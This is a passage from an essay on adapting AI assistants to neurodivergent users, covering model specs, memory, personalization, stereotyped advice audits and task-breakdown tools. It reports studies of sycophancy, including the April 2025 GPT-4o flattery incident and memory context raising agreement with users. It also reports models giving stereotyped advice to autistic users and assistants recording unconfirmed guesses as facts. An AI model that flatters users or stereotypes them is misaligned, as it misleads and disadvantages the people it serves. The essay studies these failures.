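Shared rules also make it easier to hold a company to account. If OpenAI publishes how a model should behave, users can tell whether an annoying behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice, and they can object to the choice. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Spec. Heavily personalised assistants are harder to criticise collectively. If one of two dyslexic users gets worse answers, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is the model, their settings or information the assistant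 has stored about one of them.

Two people who ask what a late tax return will cost should get the same figures, whatever either has disclosed about a diagnosis. This equal treatment can't be assumed, because chatbots in the audit gave stereotyped advice after users disclosed autism. A rule that adaptation can change the presentation but not the facts would protect users who disclose a condition, if the model follows it.

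It is hard to know how often models follow published rules. OpenAI tests adherence to the Spec with 596 prompts covering 225 "focus areas", an average of fewer than three prompts each. The prompts are short conversations, so they cannot show whether a model still gives one step at a time after a month. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds some evidence about adherence, both from how models behave and from the processes developers follow, but with significant gaps. A published rule gives users grounds for complaint when a model breaks it, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

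### The case for personalization

No default suits everyone. In the earlier example of 100 raters, giving everyone the popular answer failed ten of them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could serve people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in the population would give it. A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular perspective or set of preferences on request.

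Of these approaches, steerability is the right aim here. An Overton-pluralistic reply to the tax question might contain both the full guide and the single first step, which would give the man even more to read. A distributionally pluralistic model would give him the single step one time in ten, which suits researchers simulating public opinion but not him. Choosing steerability still leaves open who does the steering.

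Users currently do most of the adaptation themselves by writing prompts, but those instructions may not last. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may cut the history of a very long conversation, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know what was removed. A request for short answers made at the start could be lost this way, and the user would notice only that the answers had become long again.

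Memory can reduce this work. Under the new Spec, the model should carry over the preferences and corrections people have already given so they don't have to repeat themselves, 日本時事新聞 reports. It should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. Cornelißen adds that an inferred preference may never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If the model has stored a guess that the man likes brief answers and he asks for a full explanation one evening, it should give him one.

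*Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists accessibility, efficiency and user autonomy among the benefits of fitting language models to individuals. The risks it lists include over-reliance, loss of privacy, profiling that reduces people to a category, and the effort of giving the system feedback. Personalization can therefore add to the work it is supposed to remove. A product that asked its user to rate every answer would be a poor fit for someone who struggles to finish tasks.

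### Whether memory makes assistants more flattering

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is a serious objection to personalization because a model that knows more about a user has more to agree with. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, even though, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out, the company's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. In a review the following month, OpenAI suggested that several changes, including some to its use of feedback and memory, had together caused the problem. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

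In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without that context. Models tended to agree with the user more when they had the context. Condensed memory profiles, which resemble the summaries a product might store, produced the largest increases, including one of 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected users' viewpoints more only when they could infer them accurately.

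Storing only preferences about format may not be enough to solve this problem. In the same study, some models agreed with users more even when the added context was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the increase was 15%. A long history may therefore make a model more likely to agree, whatever the history contains. A one-line note asking for short steps is presumably much safer than a personality profile, but the study did not compare them.

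The effect of personalization also depends on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence in LLMs* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgments and debates. Personalization generally made the models more validating and deferential in tone. It also made them more willing to challenge the user's assumptions when they acted as advisers, but more likely to give up their position when they acted as a social peer. An assistant that coaches someone through a tax return may therefore be less likely to give in to them than one they treat as a friend.

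These studies give developers a reason to check for flattery each time they add a memory feature, but they do not show that personalization has to cause it. Both tested models that have since been replaced, and neither focused on neurodivergent users. The October revision at least sets the right target. Newsroom America reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from a guess about what they would like to hear.

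### Shared limits with adjustable defaults

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control. Law and regulation would set limits that nobody can remove, companies and other organisations would add their own requirements within those limits, and individuals would adjust whatever is left open. This is the sensible middle position, and OpenAI and Anthropic already follow something like it. A user can change how an answer looks almost freely and its content only in some ways, but can't change the safety rules.

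People who accept this arrangement can still disagree about what counts as style. When OpenAI retired most of its style guidance, it also dropped sections on loving humanity and being curious, and Mowshowitz objects that these were never just stylistic preferences. Warmth is similarly hard to classify. For an autistic user who wants the answer without the pleasantries, it is a matter of style that they should be able to turn down, but a cold reply could harm someone who is confiding in the assistant during a crisis. A workable rule might let users remove expressions of warmth while the model still attends to whether they are safe.

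Product settings have been neglected compared with shared rules and personal instructions. They require far less of the user than a written prompt, since choosing "one step at a time" from a menu takes no skill at prompting, and they apply from the start of each chat. OpenAI's menu covers warmth and emoji, which are easier to offer as menu options than the size of a step but probably matter less to the man with the tax return.

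But settings can stop working as expected without the user changing anything. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings and mistakenly reduced it at the Extended setting too, which some people choose for more careful answers. The Extended setting kept its name but behaved differently for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored it on February 4. In May, the company removed canvas, a separate workspace for writing and code, from two newer models. People who build routines around a feature need notice of such changes, and preferably the option to keep the old version for a while.

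### Universal design or individual accommodation

Disability advocates and designers have long argued over a similar choice. Universal design, a term popularised by the American architect Ronald Mace in the 1980s, means making things that as many people as possible can use without special adaptation, such as a building with a level entrance. Accommodation means changing something for a particular person who needs it, such as giving one worker a quiet room. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, calls for both.

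Universal design lets people use a level entrance without disclosing a diagnosis, gathering evidence or persuading a manager. Accommodation puts this work on the people who have the least energy for it, much as assistants do when users must write prompts to get responses that suit them. Universal design can't meet every need, though, because needs conflict. Lowered kerbs help wheelchair users and people pushing prams, but they removed the edge that blind pedestrians had used to detect the road, so planners added textured paving to replace it.

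Some readers use bullet points to keep their place, and others find a page of them cluttered, so OpenAI could not have pleased both groups when it cut back on bullets in May. A format that divides readers this way should be a product setting. An adaptation is a good candidate for everyone's default if it helps some people a great deal, inconveniences the rest little, and is easy to undo.

Putting the most important information first seems to pass this test. OpenAI made that change to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, for everyone and without reference to disability. A full guide to late tax returns could begin with the one thing to do today, so the man could stop there and others could read on. Literal wording in instructions also passes, since few people would miss "get the ball rolling" in a guide to a tax form. Telling new users that they can ask for smaller steps passes too, since some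 never discover the option, but the assistant should probably do this only once. In March 2026 OpenAI had to reduce how often its models ended replies with teasers such as "If you want…".

The choice of default should depend on how much effort it takes to switch, as well as how many people prefer each answer. Suppose ten people in 100 want the short answer and the other 90 want the long one. If the long answer is the default, each of the ten needs ten minutes to find and write the right instruction, a one-time total of 100 minutes. If the short answer is the default, each of the 90 spends two seconds tapping "more", a total of three minutes per question. The short default would therefore take less of the group's time over the first 33 questions, even though only a tenth of the group prefers it.

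After that, the long default is better, provided all ten people found the instruction. Anyone who never finds it keeps getting the wrong answer, and the calculation leaves out that loss. It also leaves out that the 90 could change a setting once and stop tapping. A menu that took ten seconds to use would make the choice of default much less important, which is a good reason to build one.

### Six requests from one user

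Suppose the man with the late return types six requests into the custom instructions box. They look similar, but the company and its model can meet them at different levels.

| Request | Where it can be granted | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Short steps | Personal instruction, at guideline level | Facts he needs must still reach him |
| No metaphors | Personal instruction, at guideline level | The model may slip |
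| Daily check-ins | Product feature | The product needs a schedule and his permission |
| "Never disagree with me" | Personal instruction, in part | Tone can change more freely than facts |
| "Do not let me change topic" | Personal instruction, weakly | His next message has equal authority |
| "Remember my diagnosis" | Product memory, if he turns it on | The model should use it only where relevant |

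Short steps are the easiest request to grant, and a menu setting would work as well as a written instruction. But a higher rule still applies, because under the October 2025 edition, deliberately withholding something that would materially change a user's understanding is a form of lying. If his penalty is growing every month, the first step should include a line saying so, which still keeps the answer short. He asked for less to do at once, and nothing in that request suggests he doesn't want to know about the penalty.

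No rule prevents a user from banning metaphors, but ordinary English is full of them, and a model that tried to remove every one would struggle with "deadline" and "tax burden". The user probably means expressions that he has to decode. The ban should also not apply when he asks for a birthday poem. The model can use context to settle this kind of exception at guideline level.

Daily check-ins depend on the product because a chat model produces text only when something prompts it. If the product has no scheduler, the model should tell him so and not promise to be in touch tomorrow. If it has one, the check-ins become actions the model takes on his behalf. The October 2025 edition requires an agreed scope for such actions, with a time limit after which the model stops until the user confirms again. This is a reasonable safeguard against forgotten software agents, but it would be a nuisance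 for someone who needs reminders because he forgets to renew things, so renewing should take a single tap. That month OpenAI also added a root-level section, which he cannot waive, to discourage language that fosters isolation or emotional reliance. A check-in can therefore ask whether he found last year's return, but it shouldn't say that the assistant missed him.

"Never disagree with me" could mean several things. The user may be tired of arguments after he has made a decision, or he may find criticism so painful that he stops reading. The model can meet both needs by stating a concern once, gently, and then helping with what he has chosen. But if he wrongly believes he owes nothing until the tax office writes to him, agreeing would cost him money.

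Under OpenAI's Model Spec, his instruction arguably overrides truthfulness, since truthfulness is a user-level default and the instruction is explicit. But the model should also consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and a broad request about disagreement is weak evidence that he wants false information about his taxes. Claude's constitution is stricter. Claude could soften the correction or keep an unwanted opinion to itself, but it could not sincerely tell him that he was right.

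The instruction "Do not let me change topic" conflicts with the rule that a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level. When he asks about new laptops halfway through the return, that message has the same authority as the instruction it breaks. 日本時事新聞 describes a similar example from the October 2026 Spec, in which a user who asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse later wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding, because placing the order straight away would ignore the earlier request and flatly refusing would take it too far.

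The man could bind himself more firmly by choosing a different product. A coaching app could have a developer-level instruction to stay on one task until the session ends. He would have no authority to override it from the chat, though he could still close the app. OpenAI's example of a recipe assistant that declines to discuss sports news works the same way. It is harder to decide how far an assistant should hold people to their earlier wishes, a question that also arises when the assistant thinks the new choice is a mistake.

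His last request needs a memory feature that is switched on, and the model must not claim to have saved the diagnosis unless it can confirm that it has. Cornelißen reports that, under the October revision, the model should not use context "merely because it is available" and should keep private information out of places where it does not belong. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. Likewise, an email asking the man's manager for a day off to do his taxes should not mention his ADHD. If he asks how the model has used what it remembers, it should answer fully and accurately. The model would still learn much less about what he wants from the diagnosis than from the first request on his list.

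## Finding out what a user needs without guessing from a diagnosis

People who tell an assistant that they are autistic or have ADHD usually hope for advice that suits them better. But people with the same diagnosis can have very different needs, so adapting to the label alone means guessing what the user needs. When researchers tested how models respond to users who say they are autistic, the models mostly assumed that the user should avoid things.

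### How disclosing autism changes advice

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 pieces of advice from six language models. They started from 12 documented stereotypes of autistic people, including that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, creative and uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma in the form "Should I do A or B?" In the introversion dilemma, a user who is drained after a long day asks whether to rest or join coworkers for drinks to bond with the team. Each model then wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, for a total of 120 per stereotype.

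The researchers first checked that the stereotyped traits affected the advice at all. They added self-descriptions such as "I have poor social skills" or "I have good social skills", and the advice changed significantly in 64 of the 72 pairings of a model with a stereotype. They then ran every dilemma ten times with a statement that the user was autistic and ten times without one. They measured the change as follows:

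gap = |P1 − P2| / max(P1, P2)

P1 is the share of answers that recommend a particular option when the user discloses a diagnosis, and P2 is the share when the user does not. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time without disclosure. The difference is 58.9 percentage points, and dividing it by 74.4 gives a gap of 0.79. A gap of 0 would mean disclosure did not change how often the model recommended the option.

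Disclosing autism shifted the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 pairings, mostly towards avoidance. Models more often told autistic users to decline invitations, stick with a familiar favourite, stay at home instead of going on a date, and avoid confronting a rude stranger. Among the exceptions, GPT-4o mini advised autistic users to push for an unusual idea in a group project 82% of the time, compared with 70% without disclosure.

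The relative gap is a poor way to compare models because it depends on which option one counts. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended the familiar favourite 95% of the time with disclosure and 64% without, a relative gap of 0.33. In the same set of answers, it recommended trying something new 5% of the time with disclosure and 36% without, a relative gap of 0.86. The difference is about 31 percentage points either way. Wohn and colleagues rank Gemini among the least affected models, but that ranking might change if they counted the other option.

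The raw counts also cover answers to users who describe a trait instead of a diagnosis. The table gives the share of answers that advised declining the invitation.

| Model | No self-description | "Introverted" or similar | Autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 56% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 41% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 50% | 84% |
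| Qwen3 235B | 44% | 55% | 75% |

In five of the six models, saying "I am autistic" produced more advice to stay away than saying "I am introverted", so the models must have been doing more than assuming that autistic people are introverts. Wohn and colleagues suggest that they also treat autism as a pathology and tell users what an autistic person would supposedly want to hear. Claude's gap was large partly because it was unusually likely to advise tired people to go to the pub when they did not mention autism. Its advice to autistic users was about as cautious as the other models'.

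More cautious advice is not necessarily worse. Plenty of autistic people find after-work drinks exhausting, and nobody knows how often models should advise caution. But the models had no information about this particular person except a label. The test was also artificial, since it forced a choice between two options and models had written most of the dilemmas. It did not compare autism with another condition, such as diabetes, so mentioning any health condition might cause some of the caution.

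### How autistic people judged the advice

Wohn and colleagues showed 11 autistic adults examples of advice from AI models, and the participants disagreed about it. One "really appreciated" the cautious advice because being pushed could lead to burnout, and another found it affirming, but others found it infantilizing. When a model discouraged a user from asking someone out, one participant was furious about the harm such advice could do, while another thought it made sense. Some approved of the cautious advice in one situation and found it patronizing in another.

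Several interviewees first saw bar charts of the shift and assumed the models were being condescending. They judged the models less harshly after reading the models' explanations, which focused on the user's comfort. The researchers see this as a reason to give users more explanation. It is also a reason for concern, because a considerate explanation can make a stereotyped guess easier to accept and may not describe what produced the answer.

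Most of the interviewees would still disclose their autism. They liked that the answers became more specific and direct, although one found an answer so cold that he asked whether it was for Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*. Another suggested describing relevant traits without naming autism, which fits the counts in the table but requires users to know which traits matter and put them into words.

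### Other tests of what models assume

All six models have since been superseded, and nobody seems to have rerun the audit on current ones. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* is newer, but it tested small open models on a different task, rewriting sentences from Reddit in the voice of an autistic person and then of a neurotypical person. Most produced nearly the same text for both, and one often left the autistic version blank. This shows that those models cannot imitate autistic writing well, which is a different problem from giving autistic users bad advice.

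*On Speakers' Identities, Autism Self-Disclosures and LLM-Powered Robots* (2025) compared how four open models responded to users who disclosed or masked a neurodivergent identity. A simple classifier could predict from the models' output whether the user had disclosed, and more explicit disclosures produced stronger biases. Some models refused to respond.

In research outside neurodivergence, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested mental health advice from 41 models. The models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but only 66% of answers to clinicians describing the same cases. This difference is mostly sensible, since clinicians are already professionals, but it shows that who users say they are can change the advice they get.

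Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, looked indirectly for a model's assumptions about autism. They had GPT-4o mini play four characters working together on a group task, one of them autistic. They ran 30 simulations with each character in the autistic role, then asked all four a fixed set of questions. The model portrayed the autistic character as struggling, outside the norm and in need of accommodation, which it made the other characters responsible for providing. The researchers conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent.

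Because one model wrote every part, the simulation is rather like a short story by ChatGPT about an autistic colleague. It reveals the stereotype clearly but cannot show how often the stereotype affects a real user. Park and colleagues recommend that models draw on the double empathy problem, the idea that autistic and non-autistic people share responsibility for misunderstanding each other. An assistant that applied this idea might help an autistic employee interpret a manager's confusing instructions and also suggest that the manager write clearer ones.

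### Users who blame themselves for errors

A wrong guess can do more damage if the user believes it. According to a summary of Hall and colleagues' study of Mentra's career chatbot, the chatbot had access to users' work history, strengths and diagnoses, but still wrongly credited one user with a degree in graphic design. It also wrote that applicants thrived in fast-paced environments, which many of them avoid. When people typed something vague or anxious, it tended to give generic advice without asking what they meant.

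Researchers interviewed 15 neurodivergent people who had used a chatbot. It made mistakes even when it had their diagnoses. Those who understood AI better could redirect it, but many lacked the confidence to correct it, and some took its errors as evidence of their own shortcomings. A company therefore cannot assume from a lack of complaints that its assistant has understood its users.

### Asking about the task instead of the condition

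Many people already explain what they need without naming a condition. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell assistants for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. When asked whether they had disclosed a disability, six first described an instruction they had given, such as to leave out asterisks that a screen reader would read aloud. The researchers recommend that assistants act on stated needs and not ask about disability at all. Few of the 12 were neurodivergent, so the study supports this approach for neurodivergent users only indirectly.

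An assistant can start by asking what the user is trying to do and what is stopping them. When a man with ADHD writes that his tax return is seven months late, it could tell him to find last year's return and then ask whether he is missing papers, doesn't know where to begin, or is worried about the penalty. He can answer briefly without mentioning ADHD. His answer is more useful than his diagnosis, because missing papers and fear of a penalty call for different help.

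An AI assistant should ask very few questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* describes a study in which autistic users overwhelmingly preferred a chatbot to a human adviser disguised as one. The adviser often asked what they wanted to do and why, and most of the users did not want that kind of exchange. Their preference shows that a careful interview can drive away the people it is meant to help. It doesn't show that quick answers serve people well, because the researcher Andrew Begel said the chatbot's advice was no better. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to offer something useful first and then ask one optional question.

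The assistant can then offer two or three formats, which for the tax return might be the next step only, a five-line checklist, or the whole plan. Most people find it easier to recognise a format they like than to describe one, especially if they see a line or two of each. The woman with ADHD who wants to see the whole job would choose the plan, and the assistant would not need to know that she and the man share a diagnosis. GPB's *Developing large language model for neurodivergent job seekers* (2026) describes a career coach from Georgia Tech that takes a similar approach. Users choose from options such as "find a new job", set a goal with the chatbot and get a checklist.

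If the product has a memory, it should record the preference and where it applies, such as "For paperwork, give one step at a time and wait for him to say 'next'." If the note is only "has ADHD", the assistant has to guess what follows from it in every later conversation. Recording where a preference applies matters because models are bad at ignoring what they have stored. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly disregarded an irrelevant preference 86% of the time in one condition, while models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. One of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed had mentioned that caregivers help in the mornings. After that, whenever the assistant suggested an evening glass of water, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap.

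The assistant should read the note back to the user and ask whether it is right before saving it. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated users talking over many sessions to an assistant with a memory. The assistant treated its guesses about the users as established facts, the users agreed or did not object, and the guesses became part of the record. Telling the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes largely solved the problem and kept most of the improvement in quality. Real users may object more often than simulated ones, but the job seekers who lacked the confidence to correct a chatbot might not. The assistant should therefore discard any preference the user has not confirmed by the end of the chat.

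The assistant should also ask about the preference again occasionally, because the man may want the whole plan once he has filed a few returns. It could ask after he has requested more detail twice, or at the end of a large task. Asking every week would be another chore for him. The assistant can also explain why it is answering the way it is, for example "I'm giving you one step because you asked for that in March." One of Taheri and colleagues' interviewees wanted this sort of explanation, and it gives the user an easy chance to change the setting.

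Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence with neurodivergent users. Most people might skip the question and never choose a format, in which case the default would matter as much as before.

### A profile with seven dimensions

A more systematic way to record needs is a profile with a score for each one. *ATTUNE* (Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues) proposes seven dimensions for autistic users, each scored from 1 to 5.

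| Dimension | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Literalness | Flexible language | Literal language |
| Verbosity | Minimal answers | Comprehensive answers |
| Metaphor | Avoid | Welcome |
| Sensory load | Minimal formatting | High visual density acceptable |
| Pacing | Slow | Rapid |
| Emotional explicitness | Leave emotions implicit | Name emotions |
| Autonomy | Directive wording acceptable | Invitations instead of commands |

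A score of 3 is neutral and adds nothing to the prompt. Other scores add fixed instructions. For example, a user who scores 4 or 5 for literalness gets "Use direct, explicit language; avoid idioms." The team also fine-tuned a small model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, on 1,447 examples to make it follow these profiles more reliably.

The profile itself is a good idea because it describes what the assistant should do, and two autistic users can have opposite scores. Muniganti and colleagues suggest letting users set it through a questionnaire and override a score for a single session, which would suit someone who wants long answers only about a favourite subject.

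The evidence that the trained model works is much weaker. To build training data, the team used keywords to guess profiles from Reddit posts, and only 50% of the guesses they checked were right. They argue that this is well above chance and that models can learn from noisy labels. That may be accurate enough for training, but it is far too unreliable for setting a real person's profile.

Automated measures then compared 160 responses. For a user who wanted little formatting, adding the profile to the prompt, without any fine-tuning, cut formatting marks from 46 to none. For a user who disliked commands, it produced four inviting phrases, while the fine-tuned model produced five. These counts are too small to show that the fine-tuning was worthwhile. A company could get most of the measured effect from a settings page and a few lines of prompt.

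The helpfulness score, which another model assigned, fell from 4.29 out of 5 without a profile to 3.29 with the full system. The team replies that the score favours long answers, which could overload some users. This is partly fair, but when a user asked how to handle a job interview, the adapted reply only asked which part felt hardest. After a meltdown in a supermarket, it told the user that they seemed very upset. Both replies might be good openings, but they give little help. The team did not design the system with autistic people or ask them to judge it.

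A fixed rule also stops the assistant from advising eye contact or small talk, to avoid encouraging masking. Some users would welcome that, but others may decide that ten minutes of small talk is worth it for a job and ask how to do it. Refusing them would be paternalistic, so this should be a setting like the rest. The profile also leaves out step size, reminders and help with starting tasks, so it would need more dimensions, and a longer questionnaire, for many people with ADHD.

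### When a diagnosis is useful

Some tasks depend on a diagnosis. A person asking whether a cold remedy is safe with ADHD medication should say what they take and why, and someone applying for an autism support service will need the word "autism" in their application letter. Taheri and colleagues found that people mostly named a condition when asking medical questions or when they expected the label to save them a long explanation.

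Users who tell an assistant their diagnosis may still have to explain what they need. One interviewee had told an assistant that they had spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, and expected it to take into account that they could not stand, but it warned them not to stand up too quickly. If a model can fail to infer a physical limit from a diagnosis, it will probably do worse with autism or ADHD, which reveal less about what any one person can do or would like.

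Ignoring a disclosure would also be a mistake because, as Wohn and colleagues point out, a person who mentions being autistic usually expects it to make some difference. The assistant can acknowledge it and ask what would help with the task at hand. If the user says that sudden changes of plan are hard, the assistant has good reason to mention how long the drinks are likely to last and how to leave early, but not to assume the user should stay at home.

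### Inferring a diagnosis from behaviour

An assistant might also guess that someone has ADHD from their late paperwork, abandoned tasks and short bursts of messages. The guess would often be wrong, because grief, depression, a new baby or a badly designed form can produce the same pattern. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of users have ADHD, and that 60% of them show this pattern, compared with 15% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 30 with ADHD and about 143 without it would show the pattern, so the guess would be right about one time in six.

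*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) used a suitable method for checking guesses of this kind. Adolescents donated their private Instagram messages and filled in questionnaires about themselves, and ten models tried to predict their answers. The predictions were checked against what the adolescents said about themselves, and an assistant can get the same kind of information by asking its user.

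Inferring a preference is much safer than inferring a diagnosis. If a user keeps stopping after the first item of a list, the assistant can try a shorter answer and see whether they get further. If the guess is wrong, one reply is too short and the user can ask for more. If the assistant instead records that the user has ADHD, a wrong guess could affect its answers for months, and a correct one could reveal something the user had chosen not to say. People do notice such inferences. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed believed that ChatGPT had inferred their blindness from the documents they uploaded.

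Taheri and colleagues recommend that a system show users any disability or access need it has inferred, so that they can confirm or delete it. This works well for access needs, but seeing an inferred diagnosis could be distressing, since few people would want to learn from a tax assistant that they might be autistic. An assistant should therefore not infer diagnoses in the background. If a user asks whether their difficulties sound like ADHD, it can discuss the signs, mention other explanations and describe how to get an assessment.

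### Stored health information and the law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing special categories of personal data, including health information, unless an exception applies. For a chatbot, the most obvious exception is the user's explicit consent. A stored note that a user has ADHD almost certainly counts as health information. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can also fall into a special category, so the rule covers inferred diagnoses too.

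Assistants already store a good deal of this information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed ChatGPT memories and found special-category data, as defined by the GDPR, in 7% of them. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of participants. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling. According to Taheri and colleagues, the analysis covered 2,050 memories from 80 users, and the system had created 96% of the memories without a request. A person who mentions ADHD while asking about a tax form has hardly given explicit consent for the company to store that information.

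The United States has no general equivalent. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and usually does not apply to consumer chatbots. Some states go further, including Washington, whose 2023 My Health My Data Act requires consent for many uses of consumer health data and covers health information that a company infers from other data.

Recording a preference such as "one step at a time for paperwork" is less risky than recording a diagnosis, since many people without any condition would want the same thing. It is still personal data under the GDPR, which gives users the right to see it, correct it and, in many cases, have the company erase it. A detailed profile with extreme scores for literalness and sensory load might also reveal a good deal about the user, even without the word "autistic". Companies that store such profiles would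 be wise to protect them as health data.

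## Structuring answers and breaking tasks into steps

Once an assistant knows that someone wants smaller steps, it still has to choose the steps, decide how many to show and find words for them. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) studied a similar problem in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, which looked at how a tutor helped children aged three to five build a wooden pyramid that was too hard for them to build alone. They identified six functions of the tutor's help. The left column of the table roughly follows Barbara Rogoff's 1990 paraphrase of these functions, which appears in *Scaffolding Principles*. The right column applies them to the man whose tax return is seven months late.

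| What the tutor does | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|
| Gets the child interested in the task | Connect the return to something he wants, such as opening his post without dread |
| Simplifies the task so there are fewer steps | Do some of the work itself, such as sorting a list of his papers |
| Keeps the child working towards the goal | Go back to the unfinished step after a digression |
| Points out how the child's attempt differs from the ideal | Tell him which records are still missing |
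| Controls frustration and risk | Remind him that he can correct a draft before he files it |
| Demonstrates an ideal version | Fill in one line of the form with invented figures |

Task-breakdown tools concentrate on the second function, but many arguably do the opposite of what the tutor did. The tutor left the child with fewer steps to manage, while a tool that turns one job into a list of 25 steps leaves the user with the same work and more to read.

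In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) stresses that the tutor also kept judging what the child could do and adjusted the help to match. The educational software he reviewed could not do this, so learners had to choose their own support. Pea objected that someone who doesn't know how to structure a task will hardly know which help to pick: "They need scaffolds for the scaffolds." A chat assistant can do better because it can adjust to each reply, but its only information is what the user types. If the man stops replying, it can't tell whether he is searching through the box of papers or watching television.

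### Starting, ordering and estimating time

A person can know what to do first and still not do it. In *r/ADHD*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 5,379 posts from Reddit's largest ADHD forum, all about time problems involving digital technology. In 68.9% of them, the writer had turned to a phone, game or other digital activity instead of an intended task. Because the sample included only posts about such problems, the percentage doesn't show how common this is among people with ADHD. The researchers' close reading suggests that people scrolled with the deadline in mind, often overwhelmed and waiting for it to feel urgent, so forgetting was not the main problem.

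A user may be willing to start a task but unable to tell which of twenty steps comes first or which depend on others. An assistant can do most of the ordering. For example, the order of steps in a tax return depends more on the tax system than on the person filing it.

Estimating time is a separate difficulty. One forum member meant to scroll for five minutes and found that three hours had passed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that people with ADHD have trouble estimating and tracking elapsed time, though their own study did not test this.

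The wrong kind of help can make things worse. If someone can't start a task, a complete, well-ordered plan gives them more to read first. A ten-minute first step may help someone else start but leave them thinking the whole return will take ten minutes.

### How finely to split a task

Goblin Tools is a free website whose Magic ToDo page turns a task into a checklist. K20 Center's *Goblin Tools* describes the site's design as simple, with one action on each tab to avoid overstimulation. According to the education company TechnoKids, users can also choose how detailed the checklist is by setting its "spiciness". Neither description includes a test of whether users finish more tasks.

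The best figures on task completion come from a general planner app. *How do people plan digitally* (Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tracked 24,265 tasks that 957 new users of the Structured app entered over six weeks.

| Outcome after six weeks | Tasks with subtasks | Tasks without subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 45.8% | 49.6% |
| Abandoned | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| Still open | 30.3% | 18.0% |

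People were less likely to abandon tasks they had split into subtasks, but no more likely to finish them. They probably split the harder tasks, so the figures are not evidence that splitting slowed anyone down. Only 970 tasks had subtasks, and the researchers did not ask users about ADHD or other conditions. Even so, a company that counted only abandoned tasks would overestimate how well subtasks worked.

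Studies of AI tools for people with ADHD rely mostly on opinions. Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD*, built Tether 2.0, an assistant that asks about a programming task and then writes a checklist with time limits. Sixteen experts, two of whom had disclosed ADHD, watched a demonstration video and rated the tool from 1 to 5. They gave it 4.00 for breaking tasks down and 3.81 for helping people start, but only 3.31 for helping them finish. One software engineer with ADHD then used it for about two weeks and was more positive, including about finishing. But much of his feedback was about what the planner "would" or "could" do for him, and the researchers did not measure how much work he completed.

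Other designs have run into practical problems. *Designing Digital Productivity Support for Adults with ADHD*, a master's thesis by Wei and Yang (2026), surveyed 69 people with ADHD, suspected ADHD or frequent trouble focusing, then tested a prototype with 15 people. They saw strong value in its task breakdown but had trouble finding the feature and working out how to use it. In *Scaffolding Metacognition with GenAI* (Zhu, Yu and Luo, 2026), 20 university students with ADHD sketched tools that would work with them to break tasks down. Five ADHD coaches and intervention specialists saw the value but worried that students would let the tools think for them.

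The evidence from therapy is better. Zhu and colleagues describe a treatment that teaches adults with ADHD to split up complex tasks, reward themselves for unpleasant ones and picture the long-term benefit. In a 2010 trial with 88 adults, the psychologist Mary Solanto and colleagues found that this treatment reduced inattention more than supportive group therapy did. However, the treatment combined several techniques, and a therapist taught it.

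People's opinions of a tool may also differ from its effects. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), which was not about neurodivergent users, tested support for setting goals and splitting up writing tasks. Participants wrote better-organised and more actionable texts, but they found the support less helpful and felt that the work took more mental effort. A company that kept only the highest-rated features might have dropped this one.

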